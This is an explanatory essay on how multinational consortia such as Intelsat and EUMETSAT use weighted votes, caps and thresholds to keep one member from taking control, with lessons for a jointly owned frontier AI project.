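# How multinational infrastructure bodies keep one member from taking control, and what would protect a jointly owned AI project

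## What it means for one member to control a shared body

Some infrastructure costs more than any one state wants to pay, or needs land, radio frequencies and skills that no single state has. Governments have often responded by setting up a consortium, a body that several states or their companies own jointly to build or run shared facilities. Satellite networks are a standard example. Some consortia are based on a treaty and others are companies.

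Suppose five states pay for one satellite system. One of them provides 60 per cent of the money, hosts the control centre, and has the only firms that know how to build the satellites. That state will want a matching say in decisions and probably won't join without one. The other four want a system they can still rely on in fifteen years, even if they fall out with the largest member. Founders have tried to reconcile these wishes with weighted and capped votes, limits on ownership, facilities spread over several countries, keys split among members, legal immunities and arbitration. "Control" can mean several things, so whether any of these measures works depends on which kind of control it is meant to prevent.

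### Owner, manager, host state and supplier

Four roles each give their holder a different kind of power over a shared body. An owner holds a share of the assets and usually votes. The manager runs the system day to day on the owners' behalf, so it operates the controls directly and tends to know more than the people supervising it. The host state has the headquarters, plant or machines on its territory, within reach of its police and courts. A supplier makes something the system can't do without, and can delay or refuse to supply it.

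One country may hold several of these roles at once. In the first years of Intelsat, the satellite communications consortium that began in 1964, the United States held all four. The founding texts, published in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States an ownership quota of 61.0 per cent. Britain came next with 8.4, then France and West Germany with 6.1 each. The American share belonged to the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which COMSAT (1978) describes as a privately owned company formed in February 1963 to carry out a mandate from Congress. The same texts made Comsat the manager, and because it was incorporated under District of Columbia law, it was subject to American courts. The suppliers were American too. Hughes Aircraft built the first satellite,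 and the US government controlled the launchers.

The manager's role is the easiest to underrate. A committee of the members set general policy for Intelsat and had to approve each equipment contract above $500,000. But Comsat, as manager, drafted the annual programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite, and normally chose the contractors and held the contracts in its own name. It also signed the standard agreements that allotted satellite capacity to users, according to the *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Members who vote on a budget that somebody else has drafted are at a disadvantage. The manager and its supervisor were not fully separate either. Pelton, in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, recalls that his superior at Comsat, John Johnson, became both a vice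 president of the company and chairman of the committee that oversaw it.

### Three existing bodies and a possible fourth

Intelsat grew out of an American plan for a global satellite system. The United States first considered negotiating with each country separately, but according to Pelton, the European states formed a coalition and insisted on an international organisation. Eighteen nations sent representatives to the final conference in July 1964, according to a note to President Johnson's statement on the agreements. The founders were the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they wanted a single commercial network open to all countries. At first the signatories owned the satellites directly, in undivided shares. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), in force from 1973, made Intelsat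 a legal person and the owner of the satellites. The members privatised it in 2001, but a treaty body, ITSO, remains. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) concerns its relationship with the company Intelsat, or with "the combined SES/Intelsat".

EUMETSAT runs weather satellites for European states. Its members founded it by treaty in 1986 because the necessary resources "lie beyond the means of any single European country", according to the preamble of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation for the Exploitation of Meteorological Satellites* (2017). EUMETSAT is a legal person headquartered in Darmstadt, Germany, and it exclusively owns all the data its satellites produce. Members contribute to the compulsory programmes in proportion to their national product. A council of member states makes the decisions, and a Director-General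 carries them out.

Airbus is an imperfect example of infrastructure because it makes aircraft to sell to airlines, and its founders did not depend on it for a service as a weather office depends on a satellite. It is still relevant because governments started it together, each with a national industry to protect. *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)* traces it to a memorandum that West Germany, Britain and France signed in September 1967. The British government pulled out in 1969, but the British firm Hawker-Siddeley stayed on as a participant. In December 1970 the French and German partners formed Airbus Industrie to coordinate the work and market the aircraft. FlightGlobal describes it as a 50/50 venture in the form of a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal structure that lets independent companies work together without merging. Spain's CASA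 soon took 4.2 per cent, and British Aerospace joined in 1979. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into one company, today's Airbus. Airbus' *General information* still lists holding companies of those three governments as shareholders.

| Role | Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 | EUMETSAT | Airbus Industrie, 1970 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The signatories, 61.0% American at the start | The organisation itself | The partner companies |
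| Manager | Comsat, an American company | Director-General and secretariat | The grouping, for sales and coordination |
| Host state | United States | Germany | France, for the headquarters and first assembly |
| Supplier | Mainly American firms, with American launchers | European Space Agency, for the first satellites | The same partner companies |

Intelsat was the only body with the same country in every row of the table. Airbus's owners also built its aircraft, so each partner could use its role as a supplier to put pressure on the others.

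The possible fourth body is a frontier AI project owned by several governments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Training such a model produces its model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Unlike taking over a satellite, copying the weights leaves the other owners with everything they had, so they may not notice.

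Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match the best human workers at practically all economically important mental work. A later Forethought proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, treats control by one member as one of the main dangers. It suggests that most of the gains would come from a project that has a monopoly on AGI development and also limits the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Without that limit, a monopoly would make the project more valuable to whoever took it over.

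### Capture, and four forms of control

A member captures a shared body when it gains the power to direct the body, or to use the body's assets alone, against the agreed rules or the will of the other members. It can do this without breaking any rule if the rules favor it enough. It can also take control of the assets while the body's council continues to meet with no assets to govern.

Control takes four forms, and a defence against one may do nothing about the rest.

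A member can decide alone if it has enough votes or authority to pass a decision without any other member. In the first Intelsat committee, the United States could outvote all the other members combined on ordinary matters, as long as enough members were present.

A sole veto is one member's power to block a decision that all the others want. Any EUMETSAT member can stop a new compulsory programme, since the council must adopt it unanimously.

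Physical seizure needs no votes. If German police occupied the Darmstadt headquarters and took over its equipment, Germany would have a hold on the system whatever the council decided. (The example is hypothetical.)

A government can put pressure on a shared body from outside through law or supply. Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from military satellite systems because of American arms-export rules, as Forethought notes, and no vote in any Intelsat organ could change those rules. In AI, Taiwan and the Netherlands could apply similar pressure, because TSMC and ASML provide parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can currently replace. A government could also pressure the staff directly. The EUMETSAT convention forbids the Director-General and secretariat from seeking or accepting instructions from any government.

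Unlike the other three, the sole veto lets a member stop things but does not by itself let that member direct anything. Where every member has one, as at EUMETSAT for its largest commitments, it mostly protects small members from large ones, though it can cause deadlock. If only one member has it, the others must keep making concessions to get its consent, and over enough budgets this can come close to letting that member direct the body.

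### Leadership by the largest contributor

A large share is not suspect in itself, since the member with the most money at stake and the most engineers is often well placed to draft the plans. Leadership and capture can look much the same from outside, because the largest contributor usually gets what it wants in both. Under legitimate leadership, the other members can still vote down a proposal, inspect the accounts or insist on new terms, and the leader accepts this. The body has been captured if they have lost those powers or cannot use them in practice.

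On this view, the US exercised leadership in Intelsat's choice of satellite. The US government wanted geosynchronous satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, partly because poorer countries could use them with cheap ground stations. Forethought reports that Intelsat chose them. But American votes alone could not decide the type of system, so some other members had to agree.

The first satellite is a less clear case. Comsat had contracted for it before the 1964 agreements, which required the committee to take on existing contracts as continuing obligations, so the other members never voted on the purchase. They did accept this term when they signed, and they secured a promise to renegotiate the whole arrangement within a few years. This probably counts as leadership too, though the others could only accept the purchase or stay out. An AI project might well begin in the same way,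 with one country's companies, computers and half-finished models in place before anyone drafts a treaty.

### How to tell whether a device worked

A consortium may have avoided capture for reasons other than its charter. To test a safeguard fairly, we should first ask whether any member had a motive and an opportunity to take control, and whether it tried. If it failed or held back, we should ask whether the safeguard stopped it or something else did, such as a shared interest or a rival supplier.

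Unless those questions are answered, the absence of capture proves little. Let *a* be the chance that some member would at some point try to take control, and *s* the chance that the device would stop the attempt. If nothing else would stop it, the chance of seeing no capture is 1 − *a*(1 − *s*). If *a* is 5 per cent, a useless device (*s* = 0) leaves a clean record 95 per cent of the time and a perfect one (*s* = 1) always does. A clean record is then only about 1.05 times as likely with the perfect device, which is almost no evidence that the device works. If *a* is 80 per cent, the figures are 20 and 100 per cent, so a clean record is five times as likely with the perfect device. These numbers are invented, but a clean record is much stronger evidence for the device if some member was likely to try to take control.

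Early Intelsat illustrates the difficulty. The United States had plenty of opportunity to control it, yet members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may have encouraged this, but Forethought also gives other reasons for American restraint. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on its allies would have spoiled that victory. It also needed other countries to build or permit ground stations, and it needed radio frequencies, which an international body allotted with one vote per nation. The United States might have behaved in much the same way under quite different voting rules.

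Rival suppliers can also reduce one member's control over a consortium, and this protection doesn't come from the treaty. Pelton traces the European Ariane rocket to the wish to sell launches to Intelsat. Once a consortium can buy launches elsewhere, an American refusal to launch its satellites hurts it less.

A member can also leave a shared body instead of fighting for control of it. The British government left Airbus in 1969, when it had lost enthusiasm for the project, was short of money because of Concorde and still hoped to build a rival airliner at home. A member that can leave easily has less reason to attempt a takeover, so a body that is easy to leave may have a peaceful history even though its safeguards against a takeover are untested.

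A good rule may prevent attempts at control as well as defeat them, and a member that reads the rules, sees that it would lose and gives up leaves few traces. A lack of attempts is therefore not automatically evidence against the rule. The strongest evidence that a rule works would be a case in which a member wanted something, had the means, pushed for it, lost because of the rule and then complied. Without such a case, it helps to have records of a government dropping a plan because of the rule, or to see what the same member did on matters the rule did not cover. If it behaved just as mildly there, the rule was probably not what restrained it.

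## Weighted votes, caps and thresholds

Voting rules can stop one member from passing or blocking a decision alone. They protect much less against a host's police or a supplier that refuses to deliver. Their advantage is that members can check them before signing, because anyone who knows the shares and thresholds can work out who could pass or block a decision.

### Passing and blocking alone

Suppose a decision passes when members with at least a share *q* of all votes support it, and one member holds a share *s*. That member can pass a decision alone if *s* ≥ *q*. It has a sole veto if the others' combined share, 1 − *s*, is less than *q*, which means *s* > 1 − *q*.

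A higher threshold makes it harder for one member to pass a decision alone and easier for one member to block it. If a decision needs 60 per cent of the votes, a member needs 60 per cent to pass it alone and more than 40 per cent to veto it. If it needs 85 per cent, a member with more than 15 per cent can veto it.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, shows the effect. Its members have votes roughly in line with the capital they subscribe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, a simple majority can approve loans and many other matters, while major decisions need 70 or 85 per cent. The United States has held 16.5 per cent of the votes since 2016, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. With that share it cannot decide anything alone. It cannot block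 at 70 per cent either, since a veto there takes more than 30. At 85 per cent it has a sole veto, with a point and a half to spare. (The Congressional Research Service gives 17.43 per cent, which looks like the American share of the capital rather than of the votes. Either figure is above 15.)

Because the margin is so small, any change in the shares matters. GlobalCapital reports that if members reapplied the formula they used in 2010, China would gain more than 7 percentage points and the United States would lose around 2.5, leaving it with about 14 per cent and no veto. But the change could not pass without American votes, and GlobalCapital expects the United States to be reluctant. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* describes a capital increase that leaves all voting shares unchanged. It also says that the 2010 reform took effect only in 2016, largely because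 the White House and Congress took five years to agree on it. A member with a sole veto can therefore delay the others for years without anyone voting against them.

A threshold prevents the largest member from either deciding or vetoing alone only if it is above that member's share *s* and no higher than 1 − *s*. If the largest share is 40 per cent, any threshold above 40 and up to 60 per cent will do. If one member has half the votes or more, no such threshold exists. The United States had a 61 per cent quota in early Intelsat, so any threshold high enough to stop it deciding alone would have given it a sole veto. Founders in that position can instead cap the largest voting weight, as Intelsat later did at 40 per cent, or also require a minimum number of members to agree.

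### Voting weight and voting power

Being just above or just below one of these thresholds can matter more than many percentage points elsewhere, so voting weight is a poor guide to influence. The Banzhaf index is a standard measure of voting power. A member's score is the number of coalitions that have enough votes to pass a decision but would lose if that member left, divided by the sum of these counts for all members.

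Take three members, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1, and a threshold of 51. Three coalitions win:

- A and B, with 99 votes
- A and C, with 51
- all three, with 100

B and C together have 50 votes, one short of the threshold. A is essential to all three winning coalitions. B is essential only to the coalition of A and B, and C only to the coalition of A and C, because when all three vote together, A needs just one of them. A is therefore essential three times and B and C once each, which gives A 60 per cent of the power and B and C 20 per cent each, although B has 49 times as many votes as C.

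The counts also give probabilities. If the other two members each voted by coin toss, A's vote would decide the result three times in four, and B's and C's would each decide it one time in four.

A small change in the threshold can rearrange all this:

| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | Power of A (50) | Power of B (49) | Power of C (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A+B, A+C, A+B+C | 60% | 20% | 20% |
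| 52 to 99 | A+B, A+B+C | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | A+B+C | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

One extra vote on the threshold makes C powerless and gives B a veto. At unanimity all three are equal, whatever their weights.

The same pattern appears at the IMF. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites Leech's 2002 finding that American power was much greater than the American share of the votes, and that it declined steeply as the threshold rose. The higher threshold gives the United States its veto, but at 85 per cent many small groups of other members can block decisions too. The United States can therefore stop more decisions but finds it harder to get its own through. Whether this gives a member more control depends on what it wants, and the index understates the veto's value to a government that is content with the status quo.

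The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but real members have allies and obligations. If C relies on A for aid and always votes with it, A in practice decides alone, although the index still gives it only 60 per cent. If C makes a pact with B instead, the two can block everything A proposes. The index also ignores who writes the proposals, though writing them was part of Comsat's power as Intelsat's manager. It leaves out threats to leave as well, which may give a member that pays much of the bill more influence than its votes do.

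### How EUMETSAT's council votes

Each EUMETSAT member state has one vote in the council, but for many decisions the states in favour must also pay a minimum share of total contributions. On the contribution scale for 2024 to 2026 (EUMETSAT, 2026), Germany pays 19.88 per cent, France 13.61, Britain 13.38, Italy 9.76, Spain 6.58 and the Netherlands 4.50. The other 24 members together pay about 32 per cent, with Iceland paying the least at 0.12.

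EUMETSAT recalculates this scale every three years from income statistics. A member whose economy shrinks relative to the others therefore loses voting weight automatically, whereas at the IMF a country with a veto can protect its own share.

Article 5 of the EUMETSAT convention sorts decisions by how much agreement they need. The last column of the table below uses the current scale and is based on all thirty states voting.

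| Examples of decisions | Needed to pass | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| New mandatory programme, five-year ceiling on the general budget, new member, cost overrun above 10% | All member states | Any one state |
| Moving the headquarters, expelling a member, financial rules, data policy | Two-thirds of states and two-thirds of contributions | Germany with France, or any eleven states |
| Annual budgets, cost overruns up to 10%, annual accounts | Half of states and two-thirds of contributions | Germany with France, or any sixteen states |
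| Appointing the Director-General, operational specifications | Two-thirds of states | Any eleven states |
| Senior staff, working groups, matters not listed elsewhere | More than half of states | Any fifteen states |

Unanimity makes it impossible to decide alone, at the price of a sole veto for every member.

The double majorities stop any one member from blocking a decision alone or forcing one through with a few rich allies. To block a decision alone on the contributions test, a member would need to pay more than a third of the total, and Germany pays a fifth. The six largest contributors provide 67.7 per cent of the money, which is enough to pass that test, but they would still need fourteen more states to move the headquarters or nine more to pass an annual budget. The headcount also lets the eleven smallest members, which contribute 4.2 per cent of the total, block a change to the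 financial rules if they vote together.

When EUMETSAT's council gives each state an equal vote, Germany has one of thirty. The council chooses the Director-General under such a rule, so Germany, the largest contributor, has no formal advantage in picking the person who will run the satellites. EUMETSAT's founders seem to have recognized how important that job is.

Some of the margins are very small. Germany and France together pay 33.49 per cent, so they can block a decision because the other 28 states fall just short of two-thirds. Germany and Britain pay 33.26 per cent and cannot block alone, but they can with Iceland, whose 0.12 per cent is then as useful to them as France's 13.61 per cent would be. The next revision of the contribution scale could easily reverse these results without any amendment to the convention.

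A state that abstains is not included in the headcount, because the rules count only states "present and voting". But the contributions test refers to the total amount of contributions, so on the natural reading, Germany and France would block a decision by abstaining just as they would by voting against it.

These rules also limit the host state. Germany alone could not stop the other members from moving the headquarters out of Darmstadt. It would need the support of France, or of one or two other members with about 13.5 per cent between them. Even after a vote to move, police could stop equipment from leaving, and EUMETSAT would then have to rely on its immunities and its arbitration tribunal.

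Germany has one source of influence that no voting table includes. If departures raise every other member's contribution rate by more than one-fifth, the convention dissolves EUMETSAT unless the remaining members unanimously decide otherwise. When a member with share *s* leaves, the others' rates rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so the increase exceeds one-fifth when *s* is above one-sixth. Only Germany has a share that large on the current scale. Its departure would raise the other rates by about 25 per cent, and any one of the remaining states could then block a decision to keep the organisation going.

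The threat would be slow to carry out. A departing state stays in the general budget until the current five-year period ends, and in each programme until that programme expires. Since some programmes run into the 2040s, leaving would not save Germany much money soon, and its partners would have years to prepare.

### The 30 per cent cap

Decisions in optional programmes, which only willing members join, need the support of states representing two-thirds of the contributions and one-third of the participating states voting. Fewer states pay for these programmes, so the largest contributor can have a bigger share than in a mandatory programme. The convention limits any state's voting coefficient to 30 per cent, even if it pays a larger share.

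The headcount requirement already largely prevents one member from deciding alone. An optional programme needs at least a third of EUMETSAT's members, currently ten states, and if all ten vote, at least four must be in favour. The 30 per cent cap could also prevent one member from vetoing a decision alone, since a veto requires a third.

Whether it does so depends on which of three things happens to the votes above the cap. They could lapse, with the threshold still at two-thirds of the original total. They could be subtracted from the total, which would lower the threshold. Or the other participants could receive them.

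| Largest state's contribution | Excess lapses, total stays at 100 | Excess leaves the total | Others receive the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Others have 64, need 66.7: veto remains | Others have 64, need 62.7: no veto | Others have 70, need 66.7: no veto |
| 50% | Others have 50, need 66.7: veto remains | Others have 50, need 53.3: veto remains | Others have 70, need 66.7: no veto |

If the excess votes lapse but still count in the total, the cap never removes a veto. It only stops the large state from using its full weight to help pass proposals. If the excess leaves the total, the cap removes the veto only when the state contributes 40 per cent or less, because above that its 30 votes are more than a third of the reduced total. Only redistributing the excess to other members removes the veto at every level of contribution.

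The convention does not settle the question, and it has not come up in practice. EUMETSAT (2026) lists three optional programmes, all for Jason satellites that measure the height of the sea, with a table of contributions and voting coefficients for each. The highest coefficient is Germany's 26.37 per cent for Jason-2, so no member has exceeded the cap and every coefficient equals the member's contribution. The coefficients in each table add up to 100, which fits redistribution slightly better than a simple lapse, but this is weak evidence because there was nothing to redistribute.

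The cap is untested, and on one reading it would not prevent a veto. The drafters could have avoided this ambiguity by stating in one sentence who gets the excess votes.

### The change of launcher in 2024

At its meeting on 26 and 27 June 2024, EUMETSAT's council went against the evident interests of a large member's industry. It cancelled a March 2021 contract to launch MTG-S1, a weather satellite, on Europe's new Ariane 6 rocket and chose a Falcon 9 from the American company SpaceX instead (de Selding, *Eumetsat, citing ‘exceptional circumstances,’ switches 2025 launch of MTG-S1 satellite*). Ariane 6 was due to make its first flight on 9 July, and MTG-S1 was to have been on the third, according to ESPI (2024), a European space policy institute.

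France had reason to dislike the decision, because the French company Arianespace operates Ariane 6 and France has its own policy of preferring European launchers for its institutional missions. That policy dates from March 2006, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France and European space policy*. Philippe Baptiste, head of the French space agency CNES, called the decision "quite a brutal change", according to Advanced Television's *Arianespace loses key launch order*. Josef Aschbacher, director general of the European Space Agency, said it was surprising and difficult to understand.

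Neither man spoke for a delegation on the council. NDTV's *Europe satellite operator cancels Ariane 6 plans to go with SpaceX*, citing *Le Monde*, reports that EUMETSAT's executive committee asked the representatives of the thirty states to choose Falcon 9. No count of the council's vote or list of states that objected seems to be public. France may have voted against, abstained or agreed. The convention recommends that one of each state's representatives come from its national weather service, and French forecasters may have cared more about getting the satellite into orbit than about who launched it.

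The applicable rule also has to be inferred. A switch of launcher within a mandatory programme looks like a measure with a financial impact, which needs support from states providing two-thirds of contributions and from half of the states voting. On the current scale of contributions, France could not have blocked the switch alone. It would have needed Germany, or several others such as Italy, Spain and Switzerland. If the council instead treated the launch as a matter not listed elsewhere, a simple majority was enough, regardless of contributions.

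Under the convention, a supplier is better protected if it is written into a programme's definition, because amending the definition takes a unanimous vote. The definition of EUMETSAT's first programme, from 1983, based its cost ceiling on shared Ariane launches and let the council use single launches only by a unanimous vote. A government that wants to protect its rocket industry would do well to get its rocket into the definition before agreeing to the programme.

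EUMETSAT's switch from Ariane 6 to Falcon 9 also had ordinary reasons. According to ESPI's comment, as reported in Advanced Television's *Eumetsat explains Ariane 6 cancellation* (2024), EUMETSAT cited exceptional circumstances without saying what they were. ESPI argued that launch dates are a core requirement of a space programme and that getting them right can be worth hundreds of millions of euros. Falcon 9 had already launched two Galileo navigation satellites and two European Space Agency missions after delays to Europe's own rockets, according to Science|Business' *European satellite agency criticised over SpaceX deal*. EUMETSAT's *Meteosat satellite to be launched with SpaceX* (2024) reports that the member states still affirmed their support for independent European access to space.

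The episode is moderate evidence that EUMETSAT's second-largest payer could not dictate the choice of supplier, because France's space agency publicly wanted the opposite result and did not get it. The evidence would be much stronger if we knew that the French delegation had voted no and lost. We can't tell whether the voting rule overcame French opposition or the delegation never opposed the change. We can also learn little from the episode about Germany, the only member with a larger share, because none of the critics named in these accounts was German.

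### What unanimity costs

Getting thirty states to agree on EPS-Sterna, a planned group of small weather satellites, took almost nineteen months. The council first considered the programme resolution in June 2024, and the resolution became final on 19 January 2026. The programme costs 858.5 million euros at 2024 prices. On the current contribution scale, Germany's share is about 171 million euros and Iceland's is about one million, but both had the same power to block the programme.

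By the start of July 2025, 25 of the 30 states had voted yes without conditions. EUMETSAT's *The Authorisation to Proceed with the EPS-Sterna Programme* (2025) names the other five as Belgium, France, Greece, Hungary and Lithuania, which together pay 18.3 per cent. The resolution could not take effect until all 30 states had approved it, so any of the five could hold up the programme without voting no, just by not finishing its approval.

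The council responded by starting on a small scale. It allowed up to 13.4 million euros of commitments, although the spending plan had included 29.5 million euros for 2025 alone. It excused the five states from paying until their national procedures were complete and asked them to complete those procedures by 1 October. It later extended the deadline to 25 November, and then to the end of the year. The council said each step was needed to avoid extra costs and risks to the programme, but gave no figure for them.

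In November the council drew up a further resolution to release the full budget once states had unconditionally committed 90 per cent of the money. Under the veto condition, a state can block a 90 per cent threshold alone only if it pays more than 10 per cent. Germany, France and Britain each do, but Italy, at 9.76 per cent, does not. The programme would still have needed France's commitment, but it would no longer have had to wait for Hungary or Belgium.

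The council had used a similar device before. For EPS-SG, a much larger programme of polar-orbiting satellites, it authorised work to begin once members had secured 95 per cent of the funding (SatNews, 2014). All thirty states had committed by June 2015 (EUMETSAT, 2015). An extension of the Meteosat Second Generation programme took longer, as the council first considered it in December 2017 and adopted it in February 2020.

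These long waits differ from hold-outs, in which a member withholds consent to extract a concession. The EPS-Sterna resolutions mention only unfinished national procedures and record no demands from the five late states. The published record therefore shows only delay, though a government could still bargain in private while blaming a slow parliament.

Optional programmes let willing members proceed without a reluctant one, but they aren't always quicker. States adopted the Jason-2 declaration in December 2001, and the programme took effect in June 2003, about as long a wait as for EPS-Sterna. Jason-3 took seven months. An optional programme needs subscriptions for 90 per cent of its cost, so large payers keep much of their power to delay it. Britain's share of both Jason programmes was above 10 per cent on their final scales, so the others could not have reached 90 per cent without it unless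 somebody paid more. Britain signed for each programme on the day it took effect, though that may reflect only a deadline.

In return, members get a guarantee that nobody can commit them to a new mandatory programme against their will. Small states need this guarantee, and so does Germany, the largest payer. If two-thirds of contributions and half the states were enough to start a mandatory programme, the other 29 members could vote to make Germany pay 171 million euros for satellites it did not want. The guarantee may help to explain why Germany accepts a single vote on so many questions, since it can refuse the big commitments at the outset and its exposure is limited after that. A double majority can approve an overrun of up to 10 per cent, or about 86 million euros for EPS-Sterna, and anything beyond that needs unanimity again.

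It seems sensible to keep unanimity for starting a programme and use majorities to run it. This works partly because weather satellites last a long time. EPS-Sterna is planned to operate for thirteen years, and EUMETSAT's older satellites keep producing data while members argue about new ones. Losing nineteen months would hurt a project racing to build a frontier AI model far more.

The harm a veto does also depends on what happens when members reach no decision. If the council fails to adopt an annual budget, EUMETSAT's Director-General may spend one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, so a blocking minority cannot shut down the satellites by refusing to approve a budget. That default suits an organisation with fairly steady costs. In an AI project whose computing bill doubled every year, last year's budget would pay for only half of what the members had planned, and a member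 able to block the new budget would have much more bargaining power.

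## Intelsat: what its voting rules stopped and what they did not

The United States started with 61 per cent of Intelsat, so any voting threshold high enough to stop it from deciding alone would also let it veto proposals alone. The founders accepted the veto and bargained over how much support the United States would need from other members to pass its own proposals. In 1971 they agreed on new rules under which it could neither pass nor block a proposal alone. Because the same network ran under two very different voting systems, Intelsat is a useful case for studying how much voting rules can achieve.

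### The interim rules of 1964

On the committee that first governed Intelsat, each member's votes equaled its ownership quota. The interim agreement, as printed by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, required the committee to seek unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters. The United States held a majority by itself, so it needed other members only to form a quorum, which required the largest member's votes plus 8.5 more.

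Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5. These decisions included the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts, launches, the price of satellite capacity and Comsat's pay as manager. The United States had 61 votes, so a proposal needed 73.5. The other members together had 39, so they could not pass any of these decisions without American support, and they could not hold a valid meeting without the United States.

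The agreement also protected the American majority as more countries joined. Each new member reduced every existing member's quota in proportion, but the newcomers' combined original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent. The United States, which started with 61 per cent, would therefore keep at least 50.63 per cent (61 × 0.83). A limit of 18 per cent would have left it with 50.02 per cent, and a limit of 19 with less than half, so the limit looks carefully chosen.

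Forethought gives the first American share as 60.1 per cent and the guaranteed minimum as 50.5. These figures are inconsistent, because 83 per cent of 60.1 is only 49.9. The treaty's annex lists 61.0 per cent, and its nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100, so Forethought probably swapped two digits.

| Share of votes, per cent | At signing | With newcomers at the 17% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
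| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

At signing, the 12.5 rule gave the Europeans a joint veto. Canada, Australia and Japan could add only 8.5 votes to the American 61, so at least one European member had to agree. Britain, France or West Germany could each have supplied the remaining votes alone.

On some of the fourteen matters, the extra support the United States needed fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so the United States could then go ahead with those three and without any European support. Forethought reports that the Americans had insisted on bringing the three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the European bloc.

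If we treat Europe as one voter and the other three countries as another, the sixty-day clause has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 52 to 51 in the earlier example of A, B and C. Under the 12.5 rule, the United States and Europe each have half the voting power and the three countries have none. Under the 8.5 rule, the United States has 60 per cent and the other two blocs have 20 per cent each. Europe could delay a decision, but its voting power fell from half to a fifth when the sixty days ran out.

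The lower figure applied only to the choice of satellites for basic global coverage, which was planned for late 1967, and to the budgets, contracts and launches for those satellites and the experimental one before them. Decisions on later satellites always required the full 12.5.

Enlargement also weakened the European veto on those later satellites, without any amendment to the rule, because the margin was a fixed number of votes. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, they, Canada, Australia and Japan together had the 12.5 votes the United States needed to pass an important decision without Europe. At the ceiling, the newcomers alone had 17 votes, so the United States could in principle pass such a decision with no support from any other founder. It would have needed most of the newcomers, and the smallest of them could vote only through groups with a combined quota of at least 1.5 per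 cent.

Members had one protection that did not depend on votes. The agreement estimated the cost of the system at $200 million, and no member had to contribute to costs above that. If a member declined, the others could pay its part, and the quotas would change to match, so the member that declined would lose some of its votes.

It is hard to tell how far these rules restrained the United States, because the committee usually voted unanimously, and it could have done so whether or not the rules had any effect. The United States may have changed its proposals before meetings when it expected to fall short of the extra 12.5 votes, so that everyone then voted for them. But small members that expected to lose may also have voted yes to stay on good terms with the United States. A proposal that the United States wanted but lost for lack of the extra votes would be evidence that the rules restrained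 it, but Forethought's history describes none.

### Comsat as owner and manager

Comsat served as the committee's manager and also cast the American votes on it. Forethought reports that telecommunications carriers held half of Comsat's shares and the general public held the other half. Each group had six seats on Comsat's board, and the US President appointed three more directors. When Comsat recommended a satellite, it was advising a committee on which it held most of the votes, and its shareholders had an interest in the decision.

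The interim agreement placed some limits on this. Comsat could not set its own pay, because its pay was one of the fourteen matters that needed 12.5 votes from others. Comsat also had to give any committee member the information he needed for his work, and the committee could review and adjust its accounts.

Comsat also had a say in its own supervision. The committee needed Comsat's consent to choose technicians from other countries to help assess satellite designs. Members paid their contributions and their charges for using the satellites to Comsat. The intergovernmental agreement named Comsat as manager, and the committee had no power to replace it, even if all the other members voted to do so.

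The best documented dispute over Comsat's double role was about who should do research and development. Comsat preferred to do it itself, while other members wanted Intelsat to contract it out to firms around the world. According to a chapter in Butrica (1997), *Beyond the Ionosphere*, a NASA history of satellite communications, the share spent on outside contracts rose from 13 per cent in 1968 to 50 per cent by 1972, only because other members pressed for it.

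This is some evidence that they could get Comsat to act against its wishes. The 12.5 rule may have helped, because Comsat needed outside votes for its budgets and large contracts. But the increase came in the same years as the talks on permanent rules, when the United States had broader reasons to want the other members' goodwill, so we can't tell which pressure changed Comsat's behaviour.

### Who got the contracts

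Around 1971 the United States provided 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital and received 92 per cent of Intelsat's spending, according to the same chapter in Butrica. The other members provided 48 per cent of the capital and received 8 per cent of the spending. In effect, they got back about 17 cents in business for every dollar they put in, while the United States got back about $1.77.

The 52 per cent figure agrees well with the treaty. The American quota started at 61 per cent and shrank in proportion as others joined, so it would have reached 52 per cent when newcomers held just under 15 per cent, within the treaty's 17 per cent ceiling. The 92 per cent figure is harder to check. The chapter takes both figures from a speech that Hermann Bondi, a former head of the European Space Research Organisation, gave in March 1971, and from a 1976 book by Michael Kinsley. Bondi had spent years arguing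 for European space programmes and had reason to pick a striking number. The 92 per cent may also include launches and Comsat's own costs, which would have gone to the United States whoever built the satellites. Even if the true figure were 80 per cent, American firms would still have received far more than the American share of the capital.

The interim agreement allowed this result. It required Comsat and the committee to buy the best equipment at the best price. They had to spread the work among members, in rough proportion to quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. There can't have been many such cases in the 1960s. American firms had entered the market early and could draw on NASA's research, so a completely neutral manager might also have bought most of its satellites from them.

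The Europeans probably had enough votes at first to hold up a large contract for sixty days. They could delay an American satellite, but there was no European one to buy instead. If a council votes to reject a supplier and no other supplier can do the job, it has to go without.

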